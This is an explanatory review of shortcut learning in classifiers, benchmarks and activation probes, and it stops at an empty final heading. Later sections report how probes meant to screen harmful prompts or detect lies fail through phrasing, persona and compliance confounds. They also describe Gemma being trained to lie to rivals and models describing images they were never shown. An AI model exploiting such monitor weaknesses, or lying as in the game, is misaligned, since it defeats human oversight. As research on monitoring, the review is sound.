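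Steinmann and colleagues distinguish between misleading correlations that arise when people collect data, like the source tag, and those that exist in the world. New data from elsewhere can expose the first kind, but often not the second. For example, doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, and Zech and colleagues point out that a classifier could learn to detect the tube. It might then do well on archived X-rays from every hospital, yet miss collapsed lungs in emergency patients who don't have a tube yet. The developers would have to test it on untreated patients to find the error.

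In *Detecting and Mitigating the Clever Hans Effect in Medical Imaging*, Vásquez-Venegas, Wu and colleagues (2024) reviewed 173 papers published since 2010, analyzed 37 in detail, and concluded that most machine learning studies in medical imaging neither test for shortcuts nor report on them. The consequences for COVID-19 patients were probably small. Although Imaging Technology News' *Medical AI models rely on shortcuts* reported evidence that several hospitals had installed one of the faulty models, COVID-Net, possibly only for research, DeGrave thought clinical use of these models was rare or nonexistent.

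### One flawed model, many later uses

Developers now often train a small classifier on the output of a *foundation model*, a large network that has already learned to represent images as lists of numbers. The foundation model usually learns without labels for the later task, which is known as unsupervised learning. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) found that the model can pick up misleading cues at this stage and pass them on to the classifiers that depend on it.

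The researchers trained a COVID-19 classifier on the output of PubMedCLIP, a foundation model for medical images, again combining NIH X-rays with the online collection. Its accuracy, averaged over infected and uninfected patients, was 88.6%. It classified every NIH image correctly, but its accuracy on the online collection was 75.2%, and it wrongly classified 40% of the uninfected patients there as infected. To see whether the fault began in PubMedCLIP, they used a version of relevance propagation that explains why a network represents two images as similar. For pairs of infected patients, the similarity came from text printed on both X-rays. The analysis didn't require the diagnoses or the source of each image, so developers could run it before building any classifier.

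General-purpose models had similar faults. CLIP, which learned by matching images with text, represented two garbage trucks as similar because both photographs had a logo in the corner. A classifier built on it sorted types of truck with 85.0% accuracy, which fell to 80.5% when Kauffmann and colleagues put a logo on every photograph. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learned by comparing different crops of the same image, and on photographs of fish they responded mostly to the people in them. When the researchers kept only the photographs with people and balanced the types of fish, accuracy fell from 82.2% to 78.6% with SimCLR and from 83.1% to 75.6% with Barlow Twins. These losses are modest and could partly be because fish are harder to identify in photographs with people, but a network trained with labels from the start generally lost less accuracy on the same tests.

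Even an improvement in the data can expose a shortcut. Kauffmann and colleagues also tested a simple program for factory inspection, which flags a product if its photograph differs too much from photographs of sound products. The program missed 4% of defects, but 26% after they switched to a better method of shrinking the photographs. Its scores had depended partly on fine detail across the whole image, including the background, and the new method smoothed that detail away.

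### Can an explanation reveal a cue nobody suspects?

In most of these cases, heatmaps helped researchers find the cue. A more famous example is a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately built it to be faulty and presented it in 2016 to demonstrate LIME, a method for explaining individual predictions. It is therefore weak evidence that developers make this mistake by accident, or that an explanation would alert them if they did. In another popular story, a military network meant to detect tanks supposedly learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones, but no documented experiment supports this.

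In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested explanations on classifiers whose faults they knew. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and added a cue (a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background) to training images from one class. They then added the cue to new images that the classifier had assigned to other classes. They counted the classifier as faulty if more than 85% of these images switched to the class associated with the cue, and as normal if each cue switched fewer than 10%.

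Four heatmap methods could pick out the tag and the stripes on images that contained them, but all four performed poorly on the blur. They also highlighted the tag even when the classifier did not depend on it. Normal classifiers' heatmaps for dog photographs with a tag scored between 0.73 and 0.81, on a scale from 0 to 1, for similarity to a map that marked only the tag.

The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Participants who had not been warned about misleading cues gave the faulty classifier a median rating of 4 without an explanation and 3 with any of three kinds of explanation, so the explanations made them more cautious but did not lead them to reject it. Among those who had been warned, only the group shown results from TCAV rejected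 it, with a median of 2. TCAV measures how strongly a classifier responds to a concept that the user names, so the user must already suspect a cue before TCAV can confirm it.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that explanations contain more information than people can see in them. For each cue, they trained 100 faulty and 100 normal classifiers on simple computer-generated shapes. They then trained another network to distinguish faulty from normal classifiers by their explanations, using 70 of each kind, and tested it on the remaining 30 of each. On one collection of shapes, it identified the faulty classifiers from their heatmaps with 99% to 100% accuracy. It did nearly as well on images without the cue, where the researchers saw nothing in the heatmaps that would alert a person. On another collection, its accuracy was 72% to 83%.

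They also criticized the similarity scores that Adebayo and colleagues used. Heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the test for known cues, almost as high as the 1.000 for ideal heatmaps. This weakens conclusions drawn from those scores, but not the results with human participants. The reply also doesn't show that anyone can detect an unsuspected cue in practice, because the network learned from dozens of classifiers with the same fault it was trained to detect, and a developer with one classifier and no suspected cue would have no such examples.

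SpRAy did find an unsuspected cue, the padding around the airplanes, but a person still had to recognize what the group of heatmaps had in common. Heatmaps also don't show how much a highlighted cue matters. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* reports heatmaps of correctly detected cases that highlight the lower lungs, but also monitor wires, breathing tubes and written notes. To learn whether the answer would change without the wires, researchers would have to edit the image, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the source tag and DeGrave and colleagues did with the markers.

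### Correcting a classifier

Once developers know the cue, they can try to stop the classifier from using it. Delzer and Bender compared five ways of doing this when data are scarce and the cue almost always matches the label. Four of the methods need *group labels*, such as "horse without a tag", which give both the class of an image and whether it has the cue.

| Method | What it does | What it needs |
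|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | Gives more weight in training to groups with many errors | Group labels |
| Deep feature reweighting | Retrains the last layer on equal numbers from each group | Group labels |
| P-ClArC | Removes the direction in the network's activations that corresponds to the cue | Group labels |
| RR-ClArC | Trains the network further, with a penalty for responding to that direction | Group labels |
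| Counterfactual knowledge distillation | Adds edited images in which only the cue has changed, with their original labels | A teacher to check the edited images |

The last three methods, which use explanations, generally did better than the other two. Counterfactual knowledge distillation was the most consistent. It makes small, realistic changes to an image until the classifier changes its answer. A teacher, ideally a human expert, then decides whether the object itself has changed. If a face is still smiling but the classifier now answers "not smiling" because a watermark has faded, the edited image goes into the training data with the label "smiling". Bender helped develop this method, so an independent comparison would be useful.

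Group labels are rarely available, and marking thousands of images by hand is often impractical, so Delzer and Bender also tried to obtain the labels with SpRAy. SpRAy had trouble with complex cues and with very small groups, which are the most important groups for these methods to find. Kauffmann and colleagues instead modified the foundation model itself. They removed the parts of an early layer in CLIP that responded most to text, so that every classifier built on CLIP would inherit the correction.

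Developers then need to check that the correction worked, and ordinary accuracy doesn't reliably show whether it did. A classifier that has stopped using the source tag may even score lower on PASCAL VOC. For counterfactual knowledge distillation, Bender and colleagues proposed measuring the share of edited images on which the teacher agrees with the classifier that the class has changed. This share rises as the classifier stops changing its answer for the wrong reasons, but it reflects only the kinds of changes that the editing program makes.

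## What can a language model's benchmark score hide?

Accuracy can mislead people about language models too. Developers compare these models by their scores on *benchmarks*, standard sets of questions usually named after an ability, such as mathematical reasoning or visual understanding. But a model can also score well by picking up cues in the wording, eliminating options or remembering answers.

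### The ability behind the score

A mathematics benchmark has construct validity if it measures mathematical ability. Psychologists developed this idea for traits they could not observe directly, such as personality, and *Measuring what Matters* (2025) applies it to language models. A test should cover all the important parts of an ability (content validity). Its results should also agree with those of other tests of the same ability (convergent validity) and not with those of tests of different abilities (discriminant validity).

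*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives the example of mathematics benchmarks, whose scores should rise and fall together if they all measure the same thing. Such agreement alone doesn't show that they measure mathematical ability. If several benchmarks take multiple-choice questions from public websites, a model that is good at eliminating options, or has already seen the questions, will do well on all of them.

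A partial-input baseline checks whether a benchmark's questions contain cues that make part of each question unnecessary. They do if a model still does much better than guessing when that part is removed from every question.

### A two-sentence test with one sentence missing

The best-known example comes from natural language inference, the task that the 100 copies of BERT learned from MNLI. The *hypothesis* is the sentence that may or may not follow from the other, the *premise*. Paid online workers wrote the hypotheses for an older collection, SNLI, which has about 570,000 pairs. For each photo caption they were shown, they wrote one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. One caption described a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. The true sentence was that at least three people were on the dock, the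 possible one that she was selling the sticks to provide for her family, and the false one that she was not taking money for them.

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, found that workers often used the same tricks. They made a sentence true by replacing details with general words, merely possible by adding a purpose, and false by adding a negation. "Animal" and "outdoors" were signs of a true sentence, and "nobody" and "cat" were signs of a false one, "cat" probably because so many of the captions were about dogs. The instructions may have encouraged some of these habits, since their example turned two dogs in a field into "animals outdoors".

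The researchers trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone, using only single words and pairs of neighboring words. It correctly labeled 67% of SNLI's test items and 54% of MNLI's. Always choosing the most common label would have scored 34% and 35%. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, also trained on hypotheses alone, using ten datasets, and did better than always choosing the most common label on six. On one dataset, their baseline scored 86.6%, compared with 80.6% for the best published system that saw both sentences.

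Gururangan and colleagues then divided the test items into "easy" ones, which their hypothesis-only classifier had labeled correctly, and "hard" ones, which it had not. Three leading models given both sentences scored 92–93% on SNLI's easy items and 69–73% on its hard ones. The researchers concluded that these models relied heavily on the cues. However, the classifier had mislabeled every hard item, so the models must have used something else to get most of those right, and they may have used it on the easy items too.

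### Does the model use the cue?

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, object that finding a shortcut in the data does not show that a model uses it. They compare this to teaching a person from examples that make it possible to cheat. The person has to cheat if shown only half of each example, but may still learn the task properly if shown all of it.

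To test this, they chose items that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-based model had labeled correctly, since these were the most likely to contain cues. They edited the premise to change the correct label and left the hypothesis as it was. In one item, the premise described a little girl walking an ox in a green field, and the hypothesis, "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert", was false. In the edited premise, the girl sits on an ox carrying her through the Sahara, so the same hypothesis is true. A model that used only the hypothesis would still answer "false".

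Srikanth and Rudinger edited 300 SNLI items in this way and gave them to RoBERTa, a language model they had trained on complete SNLI pairs. It got about 73% right, against 91% on ordinary test items. Its accuracy was between 76% and 90% for five of the six kinds of label change, but only 42% when a sentence that might be true became definitely true. On another 300 items, from a related task, it scored 75–76%. RoBERTa therefore used the premise most of the time, although the cues, or some other weakness, still caused errors on a sizable minority of items. The researchers conclude that a strong partial-input baseline is a warning that models might be ignoring part of the input, but does not prove that they are.

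Editing by hand is slow, and this experiment covered only one model. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, automated the editing by replacing each premise with one from a random other item. The two sentences are then almost always unrelated, so a model that had answered "true" or "false" should change its answer. On RTE, a smaller inference collection, models did so at least 97% of the time. On MNLI they did so only 47% to 82% of the time, depending on the model, which supports the warning from partial-input baselines. The warning was wrong for SQuAD2.0, a reading test, where a partial-input baseline did very well but models trained on the full input nearly always changed their answers.

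Two versions of a model can get the same benchmark score even though they treat the premise very differently. In the same study, T5-large, another language model, scored 89.3% on MNLI and changed its answer for 71.5% of the swapped premises. After the researchers trained it with swapped pairs added to its data, it still scored 89.3% on MNLI but changed its answer 99.7% of the time.

Showing GPT-3 nine worked examples from MNLI instead of none raised its accuracy but lowered the share of answers it changed in the swap test from 93% to 62%. Passing the swap test doesn't establish correct reasoning either. Elazar and colleagues note that a model relying on word overlap would pass, because unrelated sentences share few words, but would fail HANS.

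### Multiple choice without the question

Models can often answer multiple-choice questions from the options alone. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) tested 12 language models this way on three benchmarks, and all of them did well above chance. GPT-5 got 55.7% right on ARC, a set of school science questions that mostly have four options.

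The researchers also read the reasoning that models wrote before answering. Some of it was shallow, such as picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts, ruled out false statements or worked out what the question must have been. When they guessed at the question on ARC, their guess matched the real one 83% of the time if they chose the right option and 9% of the time if they chose a wrong one. A model that reconstructs a science question and then answers it is using knowledge of science. But written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer, and Balepur and colleagues treat it only as soft evidence. They also could not rule out that the models had seen some questions in training.

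A later tool, *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026), uses this distinction to find faulty questions. In one example, the options are Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model shown only the options could choose the can because it is the only drink, or because it infers that the question is about recycling. The tool flags an item only if models answer it correctly from the options alone but guess the wrong question.

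Options also help models that can see the question. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, compared 27 models with and without options on 15 benchmarks. They measured how much the options helped beyond lucky guesses:

*E* = *A*ₒ − [*A*f + (1 − *A*f)/*k*]

Here *A*ₒ is accuracy with options, *A*f is accuracy without them, and *k* is the number of options. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly without options. With four options, guessing on the remaining 40% would bring it to 70%. If it scores 90%, *E* is 20 percentage points. In the study, models with more than about 50 billion parameters generally scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the options before reasoning. Those gains are not corrected for guessing. OpenAI's o3 had less room to improve, since it scored 77% without options. Multiple-choice scores were still a good guide to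 free-text performance if models did all their reasoning before seeing the options.

### Image questions without the image

Many newer benchmarks test models with questions about pictures. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) left out the pictures without telling the models. Four leading models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy on average across six benchmarks. The models often described the missing pictures in detail, and their explanations looked just like those they gave for real pictures.

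Multiple-choice benchmark scores include lucky guesses. On MicroVQA, a benchmark of microscope images, GPT-5.1 scored 61.5% with the images and 44% without them, so it kept 71% of its accuracy without the images. Random guessing among five options would score 20%, so GPT-5.1 kept about 57% of its advantage over guessing.

Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model on the questions and answers of ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark. Without any X-rays, it outscored the leading image models on new questions from the same benchmark and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Like the results from hypothesis-only classifiers, this shows that the test can be solved without part of the input, but it doesn't show how the other models solved it.

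To find questions that a model can answer without the image, developers often tell it that the image is missing and ask it to guess. GPT-5.1 did worse with this instruction than when the researchers left the image out without comment, so this check may miss some faulty questions. The researchers instead deleted every question that any of the models they were comparing had answered correctly without its image, which left about a quarter of each benchmark. GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the remaining MicroVQA questions. That is below chance, but the deletion had removed every question it got right without the image, so a model that always gave the same answer with and without the image would have scored zero.

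Other results suggest that models depend less on the text than the 70–80% figure implies. *Modality Fault Lines* (2026) tested 14 models that accept text, images and sound. They scored 9 to 23 points above chance with the text alone, and roughly 45 to 55 points above chance with all three inputs. On average, corrupting an image lowered their accuracy slightly more than removing it, which would be hard to explain if the images didn't affect their answers.

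Models may also have more than one way to answer without an image. Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, propose that models sometimes use cues in the text and sometimes form a false internal representation of a picture. Removing the cues would help only in the first case. Their evidence comes from probes, and they leave the causal test to future work.

### Knowledge or patterns in the test

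In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) separate what a model already knows from what it could learn from a benchmark's own patterns. They trained a text-only model, Qwen2-7B, on most of a benchmark's questions and answers and tested it on the rest, rotating the held-out questions until they had tested it on all of them. The table gives the average probability the model assigned to the right option without any images or video.

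| Benchmark | Before this training | After it |
|---|---|---|
| CV-Bench | 47.3% | 60.3% |
| VSI-Bench, multiple choice | 25.5% | 39.1% |
| MMStar | 24.2% | 29.5% |
| VideoMME | 29.2% | 33.4% |
| MMMU | 34.2% | 33.6% |

VSI-Bench, which tests spatial understanding from video, had much stronger patterns to learn than MMStar, even though the two looked equally sound before the training, when the model did no better than guessing on either. More than half of VSI-Bench's counting questions, for example, have the answer 2. On MMMU, a set of college-level questions, the training didn't help at all, yet GPT-4o could answer 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions without the images, probably from general knowledge.

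Such patterns can make training look more successful than it was. Brown and colleagues trained a video model on 10,000 questions made from VSI-Bench's templates. Its score rose from 36.7 to 57.1 with the video and almost as much, from 25.9 to 44.7, without it. The first increase could therefore be mistaken for a large gain in spatial understanding.

Tests of whether a model knows its limits can also have this fault. Some benchmarks include unanswerable questions that the model should recognize as such. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) reports that on one set, a classifier using only the question text separated the unanswerable questions from the answerable ones with an AUROC of 1. The designers had made the unanswerable questions by removing options or using standard wording, so a detector could score perfectly without checking the image.

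### Questions the model has seen before

*Contamination* means test questions, often with their answers, were in a model's training data. A model can then get a question right through memorization. Developers rarely publish their training data, so researchers look for indirect signs of contamination.

Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *MathArena*, compared models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, a US high school mathematics contest. Because one year's problems may be easier than the other's, they used human contestants' results to work out what 2024 score should correspond to each 2025 score. Many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on the 2024 problems than this comparison predicted, and QwQ-Preview-32B scored about 40 points higher. The gap was much smaller for HMMT, a less prominent contest whose problems are less likely to be in training data.

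A model is less likely to have memorized problems from new contests. GPT-5 averaged 91.3% across four contests from 2025, and it outscored the top 1% of contestants on the two with human results. High scores on older contests therefore didn't come only from memorization. Still, GPT-5 came out after the 2025 contests, so it may have trained on their problems, and Balunovic and colleagues found similar versions of eight of that year's AIME problems already online.

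Benchmarks outside mathematics have the same problem. *BenchMarker* searched the web for questions from 12 multiple-choice benchmarks and found 47% of the items it checked from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Models tended to score higher on items that were online. An item that is online may not have been in a model's training data, but the search tool also missed many items that people could find by hand.

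### Changing the question

Researchers can turn an ordinary test item into a discriminating input by editing it. If an edit changes the right answer, a model that remembers the old answer or relies on an unchanged cue will get the new version wrong. Researchers call a collection of small edits like this a *contrast set*, and the girl on the ox is one example. An edit can also remove a cue without changing the right answer.

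Balepur and colleagues give an example of that second kind. An ARC question asks what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, one that gives off heat. The options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Shown only the options, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the car engine, reasoning that it was the only one not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, which is also correct but belongs in a kitchen, the model chose the glass bottle, reasoning that the other three had to do with heating or preserving. This shows how the model chose without the question, but it might have used chemistry both times if it had seen the question.

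In mathematics, the best-known early example is GSM-Symbolic, which generated new versions of grade-school word problems by changing details such as names and numbers. If the original asks how many pencils are in 4 boxes of 6, a new version might ask about 7 boxes of 8. A model that still answers 24 has probably remembered the original. If it answers 56, it has not just repeated the old answer, but it may only have learned a procedure for that type of problem. Balunovic and colleagues therefore prefer entirely new problems to altered ones.

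Raman and colleagues gave recent reasoning models multiple-choice questions with one option replaced by "No other option is correct". In a quarter of the four-option questions, this replaced the right answer. Most models lost 2 to 15 points when they worked on the question before seeing the altered options. When the right answer was missing, the 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 recognized this 58% of the time. It was therefore relying partly on finding a plausible option, though it could also have solved some questions incorrectly and found its wrong answer among the options.

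All these tests depend on someone thinking of the right change. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that researchers often discover shortcuts by chance or intuition. They argue that studying a model's internals could reveal shortcuts without a specially built test, but that many current methods are not yet reliable enough.

### After proofs of open theorems

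Contests that ask only for a final answer can sometimes be solved by pattern matching or trial and error, so Balunovic and colleagues also had people grade written proofs. On the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the best of six models earned 38% of the points. Models have since proved theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove. Nobody had written down those proofs for a model to memorize, so the claim that language models only recall answers is false. The models may still use published methods, as mathematicians do.

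The proofs show what a model can do, but not how it answered a particular benchmark question. A model that could solve an AIME problem from scratch may still recall the answer if the problem was in its training data, and it would write the same number either way. Checking a proof by computer can't show how the model found it either, only that each step is valid. To test whether a model memorized one AIME answer, someone still has to alter that problem and see whether the model gets the new answer right.

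## When does a probe track something other than what it is named for?

Since a benchmark score can't show how a model reached its answers, many researchers study the model's internal activations, often with probes for properties such as tense, harmfulness or lying. But a probe is itself a classifier, so it can learn a shortcut just as an image classifier can.

### How researchers train a probe

A researcher runs a finished language model on labeled texts and records its activations at one layer. For each text, these form a vector *h*, a list of often several thousand numbers. The usual probe is *linear*, meaning that it gives each number a weight and adds up the results. For a yes-or-no property such as lying, it computes:

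P(lie) = σ(*w*·*h* + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here *w* is the list of weights, *b* is a constant, and σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If a model had only two activations, 3 and 1, with weights of 1 and −2 and *b* = 0, the sum would be 1 and the probability 73%. Training adjusts *w* and *b* to make the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible, without changing the language model. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) also describes a simpler version, in which *w* is the average activation vector of deceptive replies minus that of truthful ones. Both versions give higher scores to texts whose activations lie further along one direction in activation space.

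Belinkov (2021) points out in *Probing Classifiers* that researchers train the probe separately from the model. A good probe score therefore shows that the activations correlate with the property, but not that the model uses it. The probe may track a confounder rather than the property it is named for, or it may track the right property even though that property plays no part in producing the model's outputs.

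### Readable but unused

Before asking whether a model uses a property, researchers need to know whether the probe found it in the activations or learned the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, checked this with ELMo, a language model from 2018. Their probes assigned each word one of 45 parts of speech. They also created a *control task* by giving each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. ELMo could not have learned these labels, so a probe could get them right only by memorizing each word's label. *Selectivity* is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

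| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes do equally well on parts of speech, but the second can memorize almost any labeling, so its score is weaker evidence about ELMo. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0), perhaps because individual words are easier to recognize in the first. As Belinkov notes, it is less clear how to build control tasks for properties of whole sentences, which would include honesty.

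A selective probe can still detect something that the model has no use for. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks on a part of MNLI in which the main verb of every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help the networks decide whether one sentence followed from the other. They trained other networks on the same number of ordinary MNLI pairs. Probes recovered tense about equally well from both, with accuracies of 82.8% and 82.9% in one design, where guessing would give 50%. Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. With random starting vectors, accuracy fell to between 61% and 64%, but was still similar for both kinds of network. In an artificial task that required networks only to compare the first letters of two strings, a probe could still tell well above chance whether a string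 contained a randomly inserted *c*.

To find out whether a model uses a property, researchers can remove it and see what happens. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT. They trained a linear probe for a property, then subtracted the part of each activation vector that lay along the probe's direction:

*h*′ = *h* − [(*w*·*h*)/(*w*·*w*)] *w*

The researchers trained a new probe on what remained and repeated the process until linear probes did no better than always choosing the most common label. They then had BERT predict words from the reduced vectors. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. BERT's accuracy before any removal was 94%.

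| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction without the property | Word prediction without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Removing information about parts of speech harmed BERT's word predictions far more than removing random directions did. Removing information about phrase boundaries did no harm, even though probes could detect it. Across six properties, a probe's accuracy had no significant correlation with the property's importance to BERT's predictions. The researchers removed the information just before BERT's final prediction, so BERT may have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers. When they hid the word that BERT had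 to predict, as in its original training, removing phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by about one percentage point.

Removal is an intervention, so it gives more direct evidence that the model uses the information than a probe's accuracy does. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) reports a similar gap for deception, where detecting it from activations and controlling it did not always succeed together.

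### Harmful requests or familiar phrasing

Several research groups have proposed using probes to screen out harmful requests. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained such probes on seven language models, using harmless prompts from one collection and harmful prompts from another. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from the same two collections.

The probes did much worse on harmful prompts from other collections. One probe for Gemma 3 27B was 99.4% accurate in-distribution, but 0% accurate on HarmBench and 1.2% on AdvBench. Both collections contain only harmful prompts, so the probe missed nearly all of them. Across the seven models, no probe caught more than 31% of HarmBench or 44% of AdvBench. On a new collection of harmless prompts, the probes were right 79% to 95% of the time, which is less impressive because they also called most of the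 harmful prompts in HarmBench and AdvBench harmless.

When the harmful examples come from one collection and the harmless ones from another, anything that distinguishes the collections also predicts the label, as with the COVID-19 X-rays. If one collection contained mostly questions and the other mostly instructions, a probe could score well by detecting questions. Wang and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on counts of words and short phrases, without using any activations. It scored between 84% and 100% in-distribution, usually above 95%. A high score on these tests therefore didn't require access to a model's understanding of harm.

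The researchers then used GPT-4o to replace the harmful content of prompts while keeping their structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". These "cleaned" prompts are harmless, but the probes classified only 8% to 37% of them correctly and flagged the rest as harmful. When GPT-4o rephrased the cleaned prompts, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. This fits the idea that the probes relied on phrasing, although similar probes had also called most unfamiliar prompts harmless, whatever they asked for. Single words also affected the probes, which falsely flagged 40% to 80% of a set of harmless prompts with alarming vocabulary, such as a question about how to kill (stop) a Python process.

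When Wang and colleagues asked three of the language models directly whether prompts were safe, the models answered correctly at least 96% of the time on two collections of harmful prompts and two of harmless ones. It would therefore be wrong to conclude from the probes' failure that the models could not recognize harmful requests.

### Truth or the expected answer

Sometimes the property and the confounder agree on every training example. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) calls this *perfect aliasing* and studies it in a simple game. A language model receives a secret bit, 0 or 1, and should tell an ally the bit and a rival the opposite. In conversations with an ally, the true bit and the expected answer are always the same, so training a probe to detect one is identical to training it to detect the other. In conversations with a rival, the two labels are opposites, so the probe's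 AUROCs for the truth and for the expected answer must add up to 1.

Jayabahu rewarded Gemma 2 9B for playing this way until it lied to rivals every time. A probe trained only on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth when tested on conversations with rivals. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the information was still there, and the first probe's low score did not show that the model had learned to hide the truth or no longer represented it. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, which may also have helped. Because the prompt stated the bit, the probe may have detected a stored copy of the prompt rather than anything like a belief.

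More tests with allies would not have exposed the problem. In a version of the game with Llama 3.1 8B, two probes were right on every new ally conversation. On the same conversations with rivals, one had an AUROC of 0.080 and the other 0.986.

### Lie detectors and role-play

Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) looked for confounders in published probes for truth, lies and deception in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. They count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says as an ordinary assistant. Three language models answered 1,486 questions twice, once as a helpful assistant and once in the role of someone with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician or a Harry Potter wizard. In the assistant role, for example, a model said the 1969 moon landing was real, but in the role of a conspiracy theorist it said the government had faked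 it.

Most of the earlier probes separated these answers well, but they could have done so by detecting only the role assigned in the *system prompt*, the instruction that sets up a conversation. Every false answer followed a prompt such as "You are a staunch conspiracy theorist", and every true one followed "You are a helpful assistant". The researchers therefore made a *shared-persona* version, with both answers placed after the prompt that had preceded the false one. In this version, the true answer also disobeys the prompt, and the model is less likely to write it than the false one.

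They then built three tests, each of which sets the truth against one possible confounder:

- **Likelihood:** The model sees 16 rounds of a quiz that awards points for wrong answers, most of them answered wrongly. In the next round, a wrong answer is much more likely than the right one.
- **Persona belief:** The prompt states that Nora privately believes 7 × 6 is 13, but allows the reply to agree or disagree with her. The true answer, 42, contradicts her belief.
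- **Compliance:** The prompt asks for an answer in square brackets. For 7 + 6, the true answer offered is "(13)", which breaks the rule, and the false one is "[11]", which follows it.

The table gives the results for Llama 3.3 70B. Each figure is an AUROC, here the chance that the probe ranks a true answer above a false one. The probes differ mainly in their training data, which the first column describes.

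| Training data | Separate prompts | Shared persona | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, outside a chat | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| Such statements as chat replies | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Facts after a request to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Facts after a request to be honest or untruthful | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
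| Role-play with a reason to be honest or to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
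| The researchers' new probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The "Did you lie?" probe fell from 0.901 to 0.328 when both answers followed the same persona prompt. It scored 0.991 when both answers followed the ordinary assistant's prompt instead, so the drop did not happen simply because the researchers had inserted an answer that the model would not have written after the persona prompt.

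On the compliance test, eight of the nine earlier probes scored below 0.5, so they tended to rank false but obedient answers above true but disobedient ones. The ninth often ranked answers the wrong way around in the other tests. Compliance can't explain every result, though, because the probe trained on true and false replies to the same prompt did worst on compliance, yet its score barely fell in the shared-persona test. The pattern also depends on the language model, since seven of the nine earlier probes scored below 0.5 on compliance with Gemma 3 and only four with Gemma 4.

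### Training a probe on conflicting cues

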